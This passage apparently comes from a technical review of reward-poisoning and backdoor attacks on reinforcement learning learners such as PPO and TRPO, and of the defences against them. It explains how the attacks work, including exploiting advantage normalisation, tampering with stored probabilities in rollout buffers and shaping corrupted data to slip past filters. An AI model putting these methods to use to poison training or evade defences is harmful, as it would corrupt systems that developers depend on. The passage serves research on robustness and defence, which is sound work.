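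When the condition predicted that the attack would succeed, the learner adopted the target behaviour in 97% to 100% of cases. When it predicted failure, the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases, so it still worked in about one in ten of the cases classed as robust.

Because the feature-finding step is random, the same environment could be labelled robust in one run and vulnerable in another. The label therefore describes the learned features, not HalfCheetah itself. The theoretical part of *When Can You Poison Rewards?* acknowledges this and warns that there may be no guarantee for the original, non-linear environment. The paper's conclusion claims accurate predictions of attack success in the original environments, which seems too strong given that warning.

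PPO is even further from the theorem's assumptions, because it normally trains a neural network whose features change during learning, and it lacks the kind of no-regret guarantee the theorem requires. Generalisation might still have a protective effect, since a network also applies what it learns about one action to others. But the network could spread a false reward to other actions in the same way, and the linear result doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

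## What clipping and trust regions do under attack

PPO's clip range and TRPO's trust region limit how far one update can move the policy, which also limits the damage from a single poisoned batch. But their designers expected noisy data, where errors point in different directions and tend to cancel out. An attacker can make the errors point the same way in every batch, so that they add up.

### Progress on the wrong task

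TRPO's guarantee of improvement assumes exact advantages. In an adversarial MDP, the false rewards are consistent, so the advantages can be exact for the attacker's task. The theorem then guarantees improvement on that task.

For example, a one-step task might have two actions, with true rewards of +1 and −1. A policy that chooses each action half the time has an average reward of 0. Suppose an attacker swaps the rewards and the next update moves the policy from 50/50 to 40/60. The average reward rises to 0.2 under the swapped rewards, as the theorem predicts, but falls to −0.2 under the true ones.

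This update is also exactly as large as an honest one to 60/40, so a developer who monitored the KL divergence would notice nothing.

A limit on update size helps against a brief attack. In the previous section's example, a poisoned update that ended within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the clean one lowered the return by at most about 6 out of a possible 100. Later clean updates can repair the damage, but if the attack continues, the small changes accumulate.

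### How far a policy can drift

Suppose each update moves the policy by a total variation distance of at most D in any state. If a clean update and a poisoned update start from the same policy, each produces a policy within D of it, so the two resulting policies are at most 2D apart. After K updates, each is within KD of the starting policy, and they are at most 2KD apart.

Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound on the gap is useless once 2KD reaches 1. With D = 0.02, this happens after 25 updates. After 50 updates, the bound on the distance from the starting policy is also useless.

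The worst case can happen. If a two-action policy starts at 50/50 and clean training adds 0.02 to the first action's probability at each update, the policy reaches 100/0 after 25 updates. Poisoned training that subtracts 0.02 at each update reaches 0/100 in the same number of updates. An attacker who pushed in a random direction each time would typically move the probability by only about 0.14 in 50 updates, because most of the steps would cancel.

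Shrinking D slows the attacker and the learner equally. The learners that Sun, Huo and Huang attacked made about a thousand updates. For the bound to be informative after that many updates, D would have to be below 0.0005. Clean training then couldn't change any action's probability by more than 0.5 over the whole run.

Real settings are much looser. Engstrom and colleagues used a KL limit of 0.07 for TRPO on a simulated humanoid. This allows an average total variation distance of up to 0.19 per update, since the distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. For PPO, *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse* (2021) shows that clipping approximately bounds the expected distance by c/2, or 0.1 for the usual clip range of 0.2. At that rate, a clean and a poisoned policy could be completely different after five updates. This is a rough estimate, because both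 bounds are on averages over the states the policy visits.

Averaging the KL divergence over states also leaves rare states almost unprotected. If the average limit is 0.01 and a group of states makes up 1% of the agent's experience, an update that changes the policy only in those states can have a KL divergence of 1 there, which is enough to turn a 50/50 choice into 96/4. An attacker who wants the policy to misbehave only in unusual situations might therefore need very few updates.

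### Three gaps in PPO's clip

PPO's clip doesn't guarantee the limit that c seems to set. It has no effect on the first gradient step of an update, because every probability ratio is still 1. Engstrom and colleagues point out that this step follows the unclipped objective, so its length depends on how steep that objective is. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse* notes that if the learning rate is too high, the first few steps can push ratios far outside the clip range. False data can therefore do a lot of damage before the clip removes any gradient.

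Once a sample's ratio leaves the range, clipping removes that sample's gradient but doesn't bring the ratio back. Since one network produces the probabilities for all states, gradients from other samples can push the ratio further out, as *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) explains.

PPO also leaves samples with a negative advantage unclipped, however high their ratio rises. With A = −2, a sample's contribution to the objective falls from −2.6 at r = 1.3 to −20 at r = 10, and it has no lower bound. In clean training, this pushes the policy away from a bad action. If an attacker has falsified the advantage, it pushes the policy away from a good action instead, and the push gets stronger as clean samples make that action more likely.

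The last gap arises because many PPO programs normalise the advantages in a batch before clipping, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a batch has 64 samples, of which 63 have an advantage of 0 and one has a false advantage of M. The mean is M/64 and the standard deviation is M√63/64. After normalisation, the false sample has an advantage of √63, or about 7.94, and each of the others has about −0.126.

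The size of M cancels out, so a false advantage of a million has no more effect than one of a hundred. But the false sample accounts for half the total weight in the batch, because the magnitudes of the other 63 advantages also add up to 7.94 (63 × 0.126). The same is true for any batch size if the other samples are equal. With 2,048 samples, the false one has an advantage of about 45 and the others have −0.022 each.

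The honest samples also lose most of their information. If their true advantages are +1 and −1 and the false one is 1,000, normalisation turns +1 into about −0.118 and −1 into about −0.134, so the difference between a good action and a bad one shrinks from 2 to 0.016. What remains is mostly a small push against every honest action, which averages out to roughly zero over many samples.

Clipping helps here after the first step, because once the policy has made the false sample's action 1.2 times as likely, that sample's gradient becomes zero. Real attacks will be less tidy than this example, because generalised advantage estimation spreads one false reward over the steps that led up to it.

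Other parts of a PPO implementation may protect it more than the policy clip does. The standard implementation that Engstrom and colleagues studied clips rewards to a preset range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10, and limits the overall size of the gradient. It also clips changes in the critic's value estimates. If the critic's old value for a state is 5, the target is 15 and the clip range is c = 0.2, the critic gets no gradient from that state once its value passes 5.2. This slows the critic's movement toward a false target, but it also slows the correction afterwards.

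Reward scaling, another standard feature, could make an attack worse. It divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards, so a burst of huge false rewards would increase that standard deviation and make later true rewards count for less.

### How well the limits hold in practice

Engstrom and colleagues directly measured how much the policy changed while training agents on simulated robots. On the humanoid, the largest probability ratios consistently exceeded PPO's limit of 1 + c, but the average KL divergence stayed low, comparable to TRPO's limit of 0.07. TRPO also didn't keep the ratios within the clip range, but it isn't designed to.

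The probability ratio can be large while the KL divergence is small if the action was rare before the update. Suppose an update raises an action's probability from 0.1% to 4% and scales down the others in proportion. The ratio is 40, but the KL divergence is only about 0.036. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which PPO's ratios reached 40 on some tasks.

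A policy can also change a lot while the probability ratio stays within the clipping range. Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and the batch contains only the first. If an update leaves the first at 50% and moves the others to 49.99% and 0.01%, the ratio for the recorded action is exactly 1, but the KL divergence is about 1.8. The divergence grows without limit as the last probability approaches zero. Xie and colleagues note that this is an extreme case with a single data point, and that large batches normally keep the change much smaller.

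Engstrom and colleagues also trained agents without clipping to find out how much it contributes to PPO's success. Each reward in the table is an average over at least 80 agents, with a 95% confidence interval. Minimal PPO keeps the clip but leaves out the extra features of the standard implementation, such as reward scaling.

| Task | Standard PPO | PPO without clipping | Minimal PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
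| Walker2d | 3,292 (3,157–3,426) | 2,867 (2,701–3,024) | 2,735 (2,602–2,866) |
| Hopper | 2,513 (2,391–2,632) | 2,371 (2,316–2,424) | 2,142 (2,008–2,279) |
| Humanoid | 806 (785–827) | 831 (798–869) | 674 (656–695) |

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that clipping makes little difference to the reward. Their results support this on Humanoid and perhaps on Hopper, but on Walker2d the agents trained without clipping did clearly worse than standard PPO. The unclipped agents still beat minimal PPO on all three tasks, so the extra features that minimal PPO leaves out matter at least as much as the clip.

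No attacker interfered with any of these agents. The measurements show that PPO's probability ratios often exceed their limit even on ordinary data, so a defence that relies on the limit is unsound. They don't show how much further a poisoned batch would push the ratios.

### Teams of agents

When several agents learn together, their individual updates can combine into a large change in the team's behaviour, even when each update is limited. In *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2023) analysed two popular multi-agent versions of PPO that clip each agent's probability ratio separately. The ratio for the team's joint action is the product of the individual ratios, so if every agent's ratio reaches 1.2, the joint ratio is about 6.2 for ten agents and about 137 for 27 agents.

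From one agent's point of view, its teammates are part of the environment, and the environment changes whenever they update their policies. This breaks the assumption behind TRPO's theorem that the environment's rules stay fixed. Sun, Devlin and colleagues prove a replacement, in which an agent's improvement is at least

(1/(1−γ)) × ( ΣU − 2NγA_max D_total/(1−γ) )

N is the number of agents, ΣU is the sum of their surrogate objectives, and D_total is the sum of the average total variation distances by which their policies moved. If every agent's policy moves the same distance, D_total is proportional to N and the penalty is proportional to N². To keep D_total fixed, the allowed movement must be divided among the agents, so a larger team needs a smaller clip range.

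The tests used StarCraft battles between teams of simulated units. With a clip range of 0.1, the total policy change in the first round of updates grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. In a five-agent team, individual ratios overshot their limits, passing 1.2 with a clip range of 0.1 and reaching 1.6 with 0.3. Teams with a clip range of 0.1 generally kept improving, while those with 0.5 or 1.0 soon stopped, especially on maps with many agents. Clipping the joint ratio worked better than clipping each agent's ratio separately, even with 27 agents.

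All the agents in these experiments were cooperative and shared the same network. The theorem suggests that a hostile teammate could weaken the guarantee for each agent, which depends on how far all the others move. If nine honest agents each move by 0.05, they contribute 0.45 to D_total. A tenth agent that ignores its clip range can contribute up to 1, and the honest agents can't compensate even if they stop moving. The guarantee also has the same weakness as TRPO's, because the surrogate objectives use whatever advantages the agents receive.

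### Proposed repairs

Researchers have proposed many changes to PPO's clip, mainly to make clean training more stable. Nobody seems to have tested the ones below against an attacker, so these assessments are based on how each method works.

*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* reverses the slope of the objective outside the clip range, so that a sample pulls its own ratio back instead of losing its gradient. Xie and colleagues get a similar effect by replacing the clip with a smooth penalty. For each sample, their method maximises

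rA − (|A|/2c)(r − 1)²

This expression peaks at r = 1 + c when A is positive and at r = 1 − c when A is negative. If c = 0.2 and A = 2, it pushes a ratio of 1.3 back towards 1.2. This should enforce the limit better, but the sign of A still decides which edge of the range the sample pulls towards, so a false reward that flips the sign would hold the policy at the wrong edge.

Dual clipping limits the otherwise unbounded effect of negative advantages by setting a floor of kA on each such sample's contribution to the objective, where k is a constant greater than 1. With k = 3 and A = −2, the contribution can't fall below −6, and the sample loses its gradient once the probability ratio r passes 3. This limits the effect of a falsified negative advantage, but it also removes the gradient that would correct a genuinely bad action whose probability has risen sharply.

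Garg and colleagues (2021) proposed making the gradient less sensitive to extreme samples by splitting the samples into groups, averaging the gradients in each group, and taking a kind of multidimensional median of those averages. With eight groups, three wildly false samples can spoil at most three averages, and the median stays close to the other five. But an attacker who controls 5% of a batch of 2,048 has about 100 samples, enough to put some in every group. The median would then help little against small, consistent falsifications.

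*Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) measures the overlap between the old and new policies instead of their KL divergence. For each state, the overlap is the sum of √(π_old × π_new) over the actions. It is 1 if the policies are identical and 0 if they have no actions in common. One of the paper's methods, BPPO, replaces the ratio r in PPO's objective with √r. A sample with a negative advantage and r = 40 then gets about 6.3 times as much weight as it would at r = 1, compared with 40 times in PPO.

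Trivedi and colleagues claim that BPPO's clipping strictly bounds the probability ratio. That seems too strong, because BPPO uses the same min-and-clip formula as PPO. Like PPO, it leaves the first step unclipped and puts no lower bound on the objective when the advantage is negative. It also allows a wider range of ratios than PPO at the same setting, since limiting the square root of the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2 allows ratios from 0.64 to 1.44. BPPO kept improving on Humanoid after PPO had levelled off, but the paper uses "robustness" to mean training stability, not protection from false data.

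Other methods adjust the clip range for each sample. *Dual-Adaptive Z-Score PPO* (Mahmoud and Kaabouch, 2026) widens it when the advantage is unusually large and the policy already favours the action, on the theory that such samples are more reliable. This reasoning fails under attack because a large false reward also produces an unusually large advantage, which would widen the clip range.

The results are hard to interpret even without an attacker. The method scored an average of 123 on LunarLander, compared with 20 for ordinary PPO, but 185 on CartPole, compared with 388. Each average comes from only three runs, and the clip range varied only between 0.195 and 0.205. That small a change is unlikely to explain such large differences, so they may be mostly chance.

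*Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) adjusts the clip range for a different reason: a fixed range lets the probabilities of common actions change more than those of rare ones. At c = 0.2, an action with a probability of 60% can gain 12 percentage points in one update, but an action at 20% can gain only 4. If the best action starts out rare, a more common but merely decent action can gain probability faster and displace it.

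Wang and colleagues illustrate this with three actions whose rewards are 1, 0.5 and −50. The policy initially chooses them with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, and a simplified version of PPO updates it after each action. The expected probability of the best action falls from 20% to 17.6% after one update and to about 0.1% after six, even though nobody has tampered with the rewards. When they ran this example and a continuous version from random starting policies, about 30% of trials got stuck on a worse action.

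This suggests that a short attack early in training could do lasting harm. An attacker would only have to make a decent action more likely than the best one. After the attack ended, clean training might keep shifting the policy towards the decent action. However, the example leaves out the critic, which would help by giving that action a negative advantage whenever it does worse than the policy's average.

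Wang and colleagues propose a wider clip range for rare actions, chosen to respect a KL limit. With a limit of 0.01, an action's probability could rise from 1% to about 3.1% in one update, compared with 1.2% under the usual clip. The wider range helps a learner recover a neglected good action, but it would equally help an attacker promote a rare bad one.

### PPO and TRPO under the same attacks

In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) compare PPO and TRPO under attack, which few studies do. They studied backdoors, a form of poisoning in which the policy behaves normally until a particular signal, called a trigger, appears in its observations. They trained navigation policies in simulation and tested them on a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser distance sensor. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor.

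They compared their own attack, DGBA, with three earlier ones. Each attack could poison 5% of the training steps. The table shows how often the robot carried out the attacker's chosen behaviour when it saw the patch, and how often it reached its goal without a collision when there was no patch.

| Attack | Attack success, PPO | Attack success, TRPO | Normal success, PPO | Normal success, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
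| None | – | – | 91.1% | 93.4% |
| TrojDRL | 34.5% | 43.9% | 85.6% | 82.5% |
| BadRL | 57.0% | 46.5% | 87.3% | 88.2% |
| SleeperNets | 21.3% | 11.9% | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| DGBA | 83.5% | 76.3% | 89.1% | 90.7% |

Three of the four attacks succeeded less often on TRPO, by 7 to 11 percentage points, while TrojDRL succeeded 9 points more often. Huang and colleagues attribute the generally lower rates to TRPO's robustness to perturbations. They may be right, but the paper gives no error bars or numbers of trials for these rates. Even with 100 trials per rate, chance could easily produce a gap like the one for DGBA. Two PPO training runs with different random seeds might differ as much.

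DGBA's design makes the comparison still less informative about trust regions. In each round, it performs a normal PPO update on clean data. It then trains the policy on the poisoned observations in a separate step, which minimises the difference between the robot's commands and the attacker's. The poisoned data never pass through PPO's clipped objective, so clipping can't limit their effect. The separate step also seems to require control of the training program, although the paper describes an attacker who can only insert triggers into a small part of the data.

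DGBA poisons the steps whose advantages are largest in absolute value. When Huang and colleagues picked steps at random instead, its success rate on PPO fell from 83.5% to 51.6%. Which steps the attacker poisons may therefore matter more than whether the victim uses PPO or TRPO.

A better test would feed identical poisoned rewards to several learners that differ only in how they limit updates, and repeat each run with many random seeds. The clearest evidence so far suggests that such limits don't fully stop reward poisoning, since VA2C-P lowered the rewards of both PPO and ACKTR, which has a trust region.

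### Attacks on the limits themselves

An attacker might also tamper with the limits directly, by changing the clip range, the weight of a KL penalty or the stored probabilities of the old policy. A limited search of preprints found no published attack of this kind, but it could have missed one. The evidence for trust-region manipulation is therefore indirect, and comes from attacks on rewards and observations together with separate measurements of how clipping and trust regions behave on clean data.

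The stored probabilities are probably the most exposed of these targets. PPO keeps each batch in a temporary store called a rollout buffer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the buffer records the state, action, reward and critic's value for each step, along with the action's log probability under the old policy. PPO needs this log probability to calculate the ratio.

Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, showed that the buffer is a realistic target. Developers often download such components from public repositories and rarely inspect them. In their attack, TrojanentRL, a malicious buffer changes observations and rewards so that the policy learns a backdoor. Retraining from scratch with the same buffer poisons the new policy too. They tested the attack on six Atari games with an actor-critic learner, but did not alter the stored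 probabilities.

Altering the action probabilities stored in the buffer could stop chosen samples from contributing to the update, without changing any reward. Suppose the old policy gave an action a probability of 50%, but the buffer records 25%. The ratio is then 2 before training on the batch begins. If the action has a positive advantage, the sample is outside the clip range and contributes no gradient. If it has a negative advantage, the sample counts double, so the learner would be biased against the action.

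Such tampering should be easy to catch in ordinary PPO, because every ratio ought to be 1 before the first gradient step. A developer could recalculate the old policy's probabilities from a trusted copy and compare them with those stored in the buffer. This check wouldn't detect false rewards or observations, which leave the ratios at 1.

The clip range is normally a fixed number in the program's settings, and anyone who can edit those settings can probably do more damage in other ways. But training data can influence the weight of a KL penalty. Schulman and colleagues describe a version of PPO that measures the KL divergence after each update. It halves the penalty's weight if the divergence is less than two-thirds of a target, and doubles it if the divergence is more than one and a half times the target.

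Five updates in a row with unusually small policy changes would cut the penalty weight to 1/32 of its original value. If an attacker could cause such updates, for example by making all actions look equally good, the penalty would do very little to limit the policy change from the next poisoned batch. Schulman and colleagues found that updates far from the target were rare and that the weight adjusted quickly, but they trained on unpoisoned data, and an attacker might need only one large update while the weight is low.

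## Filtering corrupted data and the guarantees it gives

Clipping and trust regions treat genuine and false samples alike. A defence can instead try to find the false samples and discard them before the update. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built such a filter for policy-gradient learners in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* and proved a limit on the damage that corrupted data can still do.

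Their attacker knows the task and the learning algorithm and observes all of training. After each action, it sees the true reward and next state and can replace both with any values. Its only limit is that it can tamper with at most a fraction ε of the episodes. With ε = 0.01 and 10,000 episodes, it can change every reward and next state in up to 100 episodes.

Earlier theory mostly assumed a weaker attacker, who had to choose any changes before an episode began and could corrupt only a share of episodes that approached zero as the total grew. One method from 2019 guarantees nothing once the attacker corrupts about 1,000 episodes in a million.

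Zhang and colleagues prove three results about the shortfall, the gap in return between the learned policy and the best one. The table shows how the shortfall grows with ε in each result. The entries leave out constants that depend on the task, so they are not amounts of lost reward.

| Corrupted share ε | Limit for any learner (ε) | Natural policy gradient, bounded false rewards (√ε) | Filtered Policy Gradient, unbounded false rewards (ε^(1/4)) |
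|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

### Why some damage is unavoidable

The first result is that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall smaller than order ε, even with unlimited data. The proof uses two almost identical tasks in which the agent makes one choice and then stays forever in either a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every step, or a bad state, which gives 0. One action reaches the good state 50% of the time in both tasks. If ε = 0.01, the other action reaches it 49.5% of the time in the first task and 50.5% in the second, so the best action differs between the tasks.

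In the first task, the attacker turns a bad outcome into a good one in 1% of episodes. The second action then appears to succeed 50.5% of the time, and the learner gets the same data as in the second task, so it can only guess which task it faces. The attacker's budget is sufficient with probability at least 1/2, and the guess is then wrong half the time. So with probability at least 1/4, the learner ends up with a policy that falls short by ε/(2(1−γ)), which is 0.5 out of a possible return of 100 at γ = 0.99.

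Every false outcome in this attack is one that the real task produces all the time, so a filter has nothing to find.

### What natural policy gradient withstands without a filter

Natural policy gradient (NPG) is an actor-critic method closely related to TRPO. In each round of the version that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the learner runs some episodes and fits a linear regression that predicts Q(s, a) from features of the state and action. It then makes actions with high predictions more likely and the others less likely. Corrupted data can affect the policy only through the regression.

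If false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, a few of them can't move the regression far. For example, if 100 returns all equal 10 and an attacker changes one to 0, the average falls to 9.9. Without that limit, the attacker could change that return to −10,000 and lower the average to −90.1. With bounded rewards, the regression's mean squared error includes a term proportional to ε that doesn't shrink with more data. The policy's shortfall depends on the square root of that error, so it grows with √ε.

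As with clipping, small, steady corruption is a bigger worry than a short burst that uses the same budget, here because of the square root. Corrupting 1% of the episodes in every round adds √0.01 = 0.1 per round to the bound, while corrupting every episode in 1% of the rounds adds an average of only 0.01 per round.

The guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of features grows, and the learner doesn't need to know ε. But its constants are very large. The bound on the shortfall has (1−γ)³ in the denominator under the square root, which multiplies it by 1,000 at γ = 0.99, even though the return can't exceed 100. So the theorem shows how damage scales with ε, but gives no useful limit on the damage to a particular long task at ε = 0.01. It also applies to a policy picked at random from all those that training produced, rather than to the last one.

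The theorem also requires that the learner can start episodes from a distribution covering the states and actions the best policy would encounter. Zhang and colleagues analyse a second version that explores on its own, using bonuses for unfamiliar states. Its shortfall is of order d²ε^(1/7), where d is the number of features. Even without the d² factor, ε would have to be one in ten million to bring this down to 0.1.

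### How Filtered Policy Gradient chooses what to remove

Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG) keeps NPG's policy update but replaces the ordinary regression with one that discards suspicious samples. The filter, SEVER, comes from earlier work in robust statistics.

1. Fit the regression to all the samples.
2. For each sample, compute the gradient of its squared prediction error. This is an arrow that shows which way the sample pulls the fitted weights, and how hard.
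3. Subtract the average arrow, and find the single direction along which the arrows vary most.
4. Give each sample a score, the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
5. If the average score is low enough for clean data, stop and use the fit. Otherwise draw a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, discard every sample that reaches it, and return to step 1.

This works because a small group of samples can only move an average by being extreme. Suppose the clean arrows have a variance of 1 in some direction and the attacker controls 1% of the samples. To shift the average by 0.5, the false arrows must each reach 50 units in that direction, which adds 0.01 × 2,500 = 25 to the variance. This makes it the kind of direction that step 3 looks for.

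A shift of 0.1 requires arrows of 10 units, which add only 1 to the variance. At about that level the attack starts to blend in with ordinary variation, so shifts of order √ε can survive the filter. The regression's squared error is then of order √ε instead of ε, and taking the square root again gives ε^(1/4).

The filter removes some honest samples, but a sample's chance of removal is proportional to its score. Zhang and colleagues show that when the variance is too high, false samples account for at least half of the total score, so each pass removes, on average, at least as many false samples as honest ones. This fails if the attacker corrupts too large a share of a single round, but the attacker can corrupt only a limited number of rounds that heavily.

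The order-ε limit and the ε^(1/4) guarantee are far apart, and Zhang and colleagues leave open how much better a defence could do.

### The neural version and its tests

Zhang and colleagues tested a version built on TRPO, which differs from the one they analysed. It filters samples when calculating TRPO's policy step, where each sample's influence depends on its estimated advantage. A separate critic network supplies these estimates and then trains only on the samples the filter keeps. But the learner computes the advantages before filtering, so a false reward may already have affected the estimates for the steps leading up to it.

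The tested filter also drops the random cut-off. It makes four passes, each removing a fixed number of the highest-scoring steps, for a total of 2ε of the batch. With 25,000 steps in a batch and ε = 0.01, it discards 500 steps whether or not anyone is attacking. The developer must therefore set an upper limit on ε in advance, which the analysed version does not require. If the developer assumes 1% and the attacker corrupts 3% of the steps, at least a third of the corrupted steps remain.

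The tests used six tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with 1% of episodes corrupted. In those episodes the attacker reversed the sign of the rewards and multiplied them by a factor between 1 and 64, chosen to do the most harm to each learner. On all six tasks, TRPO learned well without the attack and failed completely under it. FPG, with or without the attack, did about as well as unattacked TRPO. The results are reported only as plotted returns from three random seeds per setting, with no table of scores. In a separate demonstration with a factor of 100, the HalfCheetah robot learned to run backwards under TRPO but still learned to run forwards under FPG.

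On Humanoid, plain TRPO was robust to factors of 1, 2 and 4 without a filter, which is consistent with the theorem about bounded rewards. FPG was robust to every factor, and its filter detected more of the false data as the factor rose.

This is good evidence that the filter works against crude attacks. However, the attacker could tune only the size of the false rewards and never tried to evade the filter, and large false rewards are the easiest to filter out. VA2C-P, which designs its false data around the learner's next update, would be a harder test, as would the action-evasion attack of Xu and colleagues.

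### Corruption that looks ordinary

An attacker who knows about the filter can keep the corrupted data within the normal spread. Suppose one action has an average return of 50.1 and another 50.0, both with a standard deviation of 10. The attacker replaces 1% of the better action's returns with 35.1, which is 1.5 standard deviations below average. The average drops to 49.95, so the learner prefers the worse action. The variance rises by only about 1%. If returns follow a normal distribution, about 13% of the honest ones lie at least as far from the average, so removing the most extreme 2% would mostly remove honest data.

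The attacker gains very little, since the learner loses only 0.1 out of 50. An attacker who keeps the corrupted data within the spread of the clean data can reverse close decisions but not obvious ones, so the filter still limits the damage.

Rarely tried actions are a more serious weakness. Late in training, a learner might try the better of two actions in only 1% of episodes, and an attacker with ε = 0.01 could then corrupt all of them. The false returns would be consistent with one another, and there would be no genuine returns for that action to compare them with. FPG's theorem accounts for this through its assumption about the starting distribution. If only 1% of the starting samples contain the better action, the factor for poor coverage cancels out the small ε, and the bound guarantees nothing useful. PPO normally has no special starting distribution, and the attacks of Xu and colleagues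 target these rarely tried actions.

The black-box attack in *When Can You Poison Rewards?* keeps its false rewards between 0 and 1, the same range as the true ones, so a check for out-of-range values would not catch it.

All these guarantees concern the average return, so they leave rare situations almost unprotected, as does TRPO's limit on the average KL divergence. A policy could contain a backdoor and still satisfy a bound of order ε on the loss in average return.

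### Working backwards from the attacker's aim

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) lets the attacker change every reward, but assumes that the attacker makes the smallest change that installs a particular target policy. Formally, the attacker picks the reward function closest to the true one, in Euclidean distance, under which the target policy beats every other deterministic policy by a margin m. The defense relies on this assumption instead of looking for outliers.

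Because the attacker changes no more than it needs to, the attack leaves a trace. The attacker pushes a competing policy down only until it is exactly m below the target. A policy further below the target was never a threat, so the attacker had no reason to push it down.

A single-state task shows how a defender can use this. The true rewards are 2 for the target action T, 5 for action A and 1 for action B, and m = 1. The attack that changes the rewards least raises T to 4 and lowers A to 3. The defender sees rewards of 4, 3 and 1 and notices that A is exactly 1 below T. If this is an attack, the true rewards must be 4 − x for T and 3 + x for A, for some x ≥ 0.

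The defender then chooses the policy with the best worst case over all these possibilities. Any policy that favours T over A could do arbitrarily badly, because x might be huge. Choosing T and A equally often gives 3.5 whatever x is. This policy's true score is also 3.5, compared with 2 for an undefended learner and 5 for the best policy.

In larger tasks, the defender solves an optimisation problem over how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting policy scores at least as much on the true rewards as on the poisoned ones. This gives the defender a floor that it can calculate without ever seeing the true rewards. The policy can still be far from the best. In a chain of four states, it scored 0.03 on the true rewards, compared with 0.34 for the best policy and −0.42 for the attacker's. (The paper's caption prints the last figure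 as the score on the poisoned rewards, but its own description of the result implies the reverse.)

The guarantee depends heavily on assumptions about the attacker:

- **If the defender sets its upper limit on m too low,** it gets no protection. A defender who looks only for gaps of up to 0.5 sees nothing suspicious in 4, 3 and 1, and adopts the attacker's policy.
- **If nobody has attacked,** the defence can do harm. If 4, 3 and 1 are the true rewards and the defender allows for a margin of 1 or more, it settles for 3.5 instead of 4.
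- **If the attacker changes more than it has to,** it can mislead the defender. Suppose it shows 4 for T, 2.5 for A and 3 for B. The defender now suspects B and splits its choices between T and B, for a true score of 1.5. That is worse than having no defence.

Even if the assumptions hold, the defended policy doesn't always beat the attacker's. Banihashem and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse it can do than the attacker's only under an extra condition, which holds, for instance, when single actions have little effect on which states come next.

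This defence works even when the false rewards look normal, because it relies on exact gaps rather than extreme values. When Banihashem and colleagues added random noise, the defence still improved the average score, but it did worse if the noise came after the attack, because the gaps were no longer exactly m. A more tolerant test for equal gaps helped, but it raised false suspicions when there was no noise. The experiments involved at most 18 states, with the full reward function available. A PPO learner receives only noisy samples of rewards and could rarely measure such gaps.

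In the journal version, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023) extend the analysis to other measures of the attacker's cost. They find that the form of the cost, and what the agent knows about it, are critical for proving a lower bound and for computing the defence.

*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) lets both attacker and defender adapt over T rounds. The defender learns its parameter from experience, and its total loss relative to the best fixed parameter grows only in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors. Defences that ignore the structure of the attack can have losses that grow in proportion to T against an attacker who also learns. The √T bound makes the choice of m less risky, but it compares the defender with the best defence of the same type, not with an unattacked learner.

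### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

Several later results protect the critic. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity, 2025) studies an attacker who, with a small probability ε, can replace each reward with any value. Under this attack, ordinary temporal-difference learning can converge to any value function the attacker chooses. For example, if the true reward is always 1, replacing 1% of rewards with −199 makes the average −1. Maity's algorithm, Robust-TD, converges as fast as ordinary temporal-difference learning, apart from an added error of order ε. However, Robust-TD evaluates a fixed policy, while PPO's critic has to follow a policy that keeps changing.

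*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) extends this kind of protection to learning the best action values from online data. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) also covers false states. It uses a trimmed mean, an average that limits the influence of extreme values, and its estimator requires the value of ε. For the same ε, the attacker in these models is weaker than Zhang's because its samples are selected at random, whereas Zhang's attacker can choose its episodes.

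Results on policy optimisation usually bound regret, the total shortfall from the best policy during training, in terms of the total corruption C. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (Liu, Wang and Fang, 2025) proves such a bound for tasks with only one state. Its corruption term is of order C/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best actions. If Δ = 0.1 and the attacker changes 1% of rewards by 1 each, this term comes to 0.1 per round, which is as much as a learner would lose by always choosing the second-best action.

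Tasks with many states are harder. *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (2026) credits Dann and colleagues with showing, in 2023, that one policy-optimisation algorithm can handle both random and adversarial losses. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) includes a bound for random losses that an attacker has partly corrupted. Its main terms are

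U + √(UC), where U = H²S⁴A log²(T)/Δ

Here H is the length of an episode, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, T is the number of episodes, and Δ is again the smallest gap.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks. Its √(UC) term grows more slowly than C, but an attacker can always reduce a learner's true reward by an amount proportional to C by disguising the best action until the budget runs out. The bound therefore presumably measures regret on the corrupted losses. U is also very large. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode, Δ = 0.1 and a million episodes, U is about 3.8 billion, while the regret can't exceed 10 million if each step's loss lies between 0 and 1.

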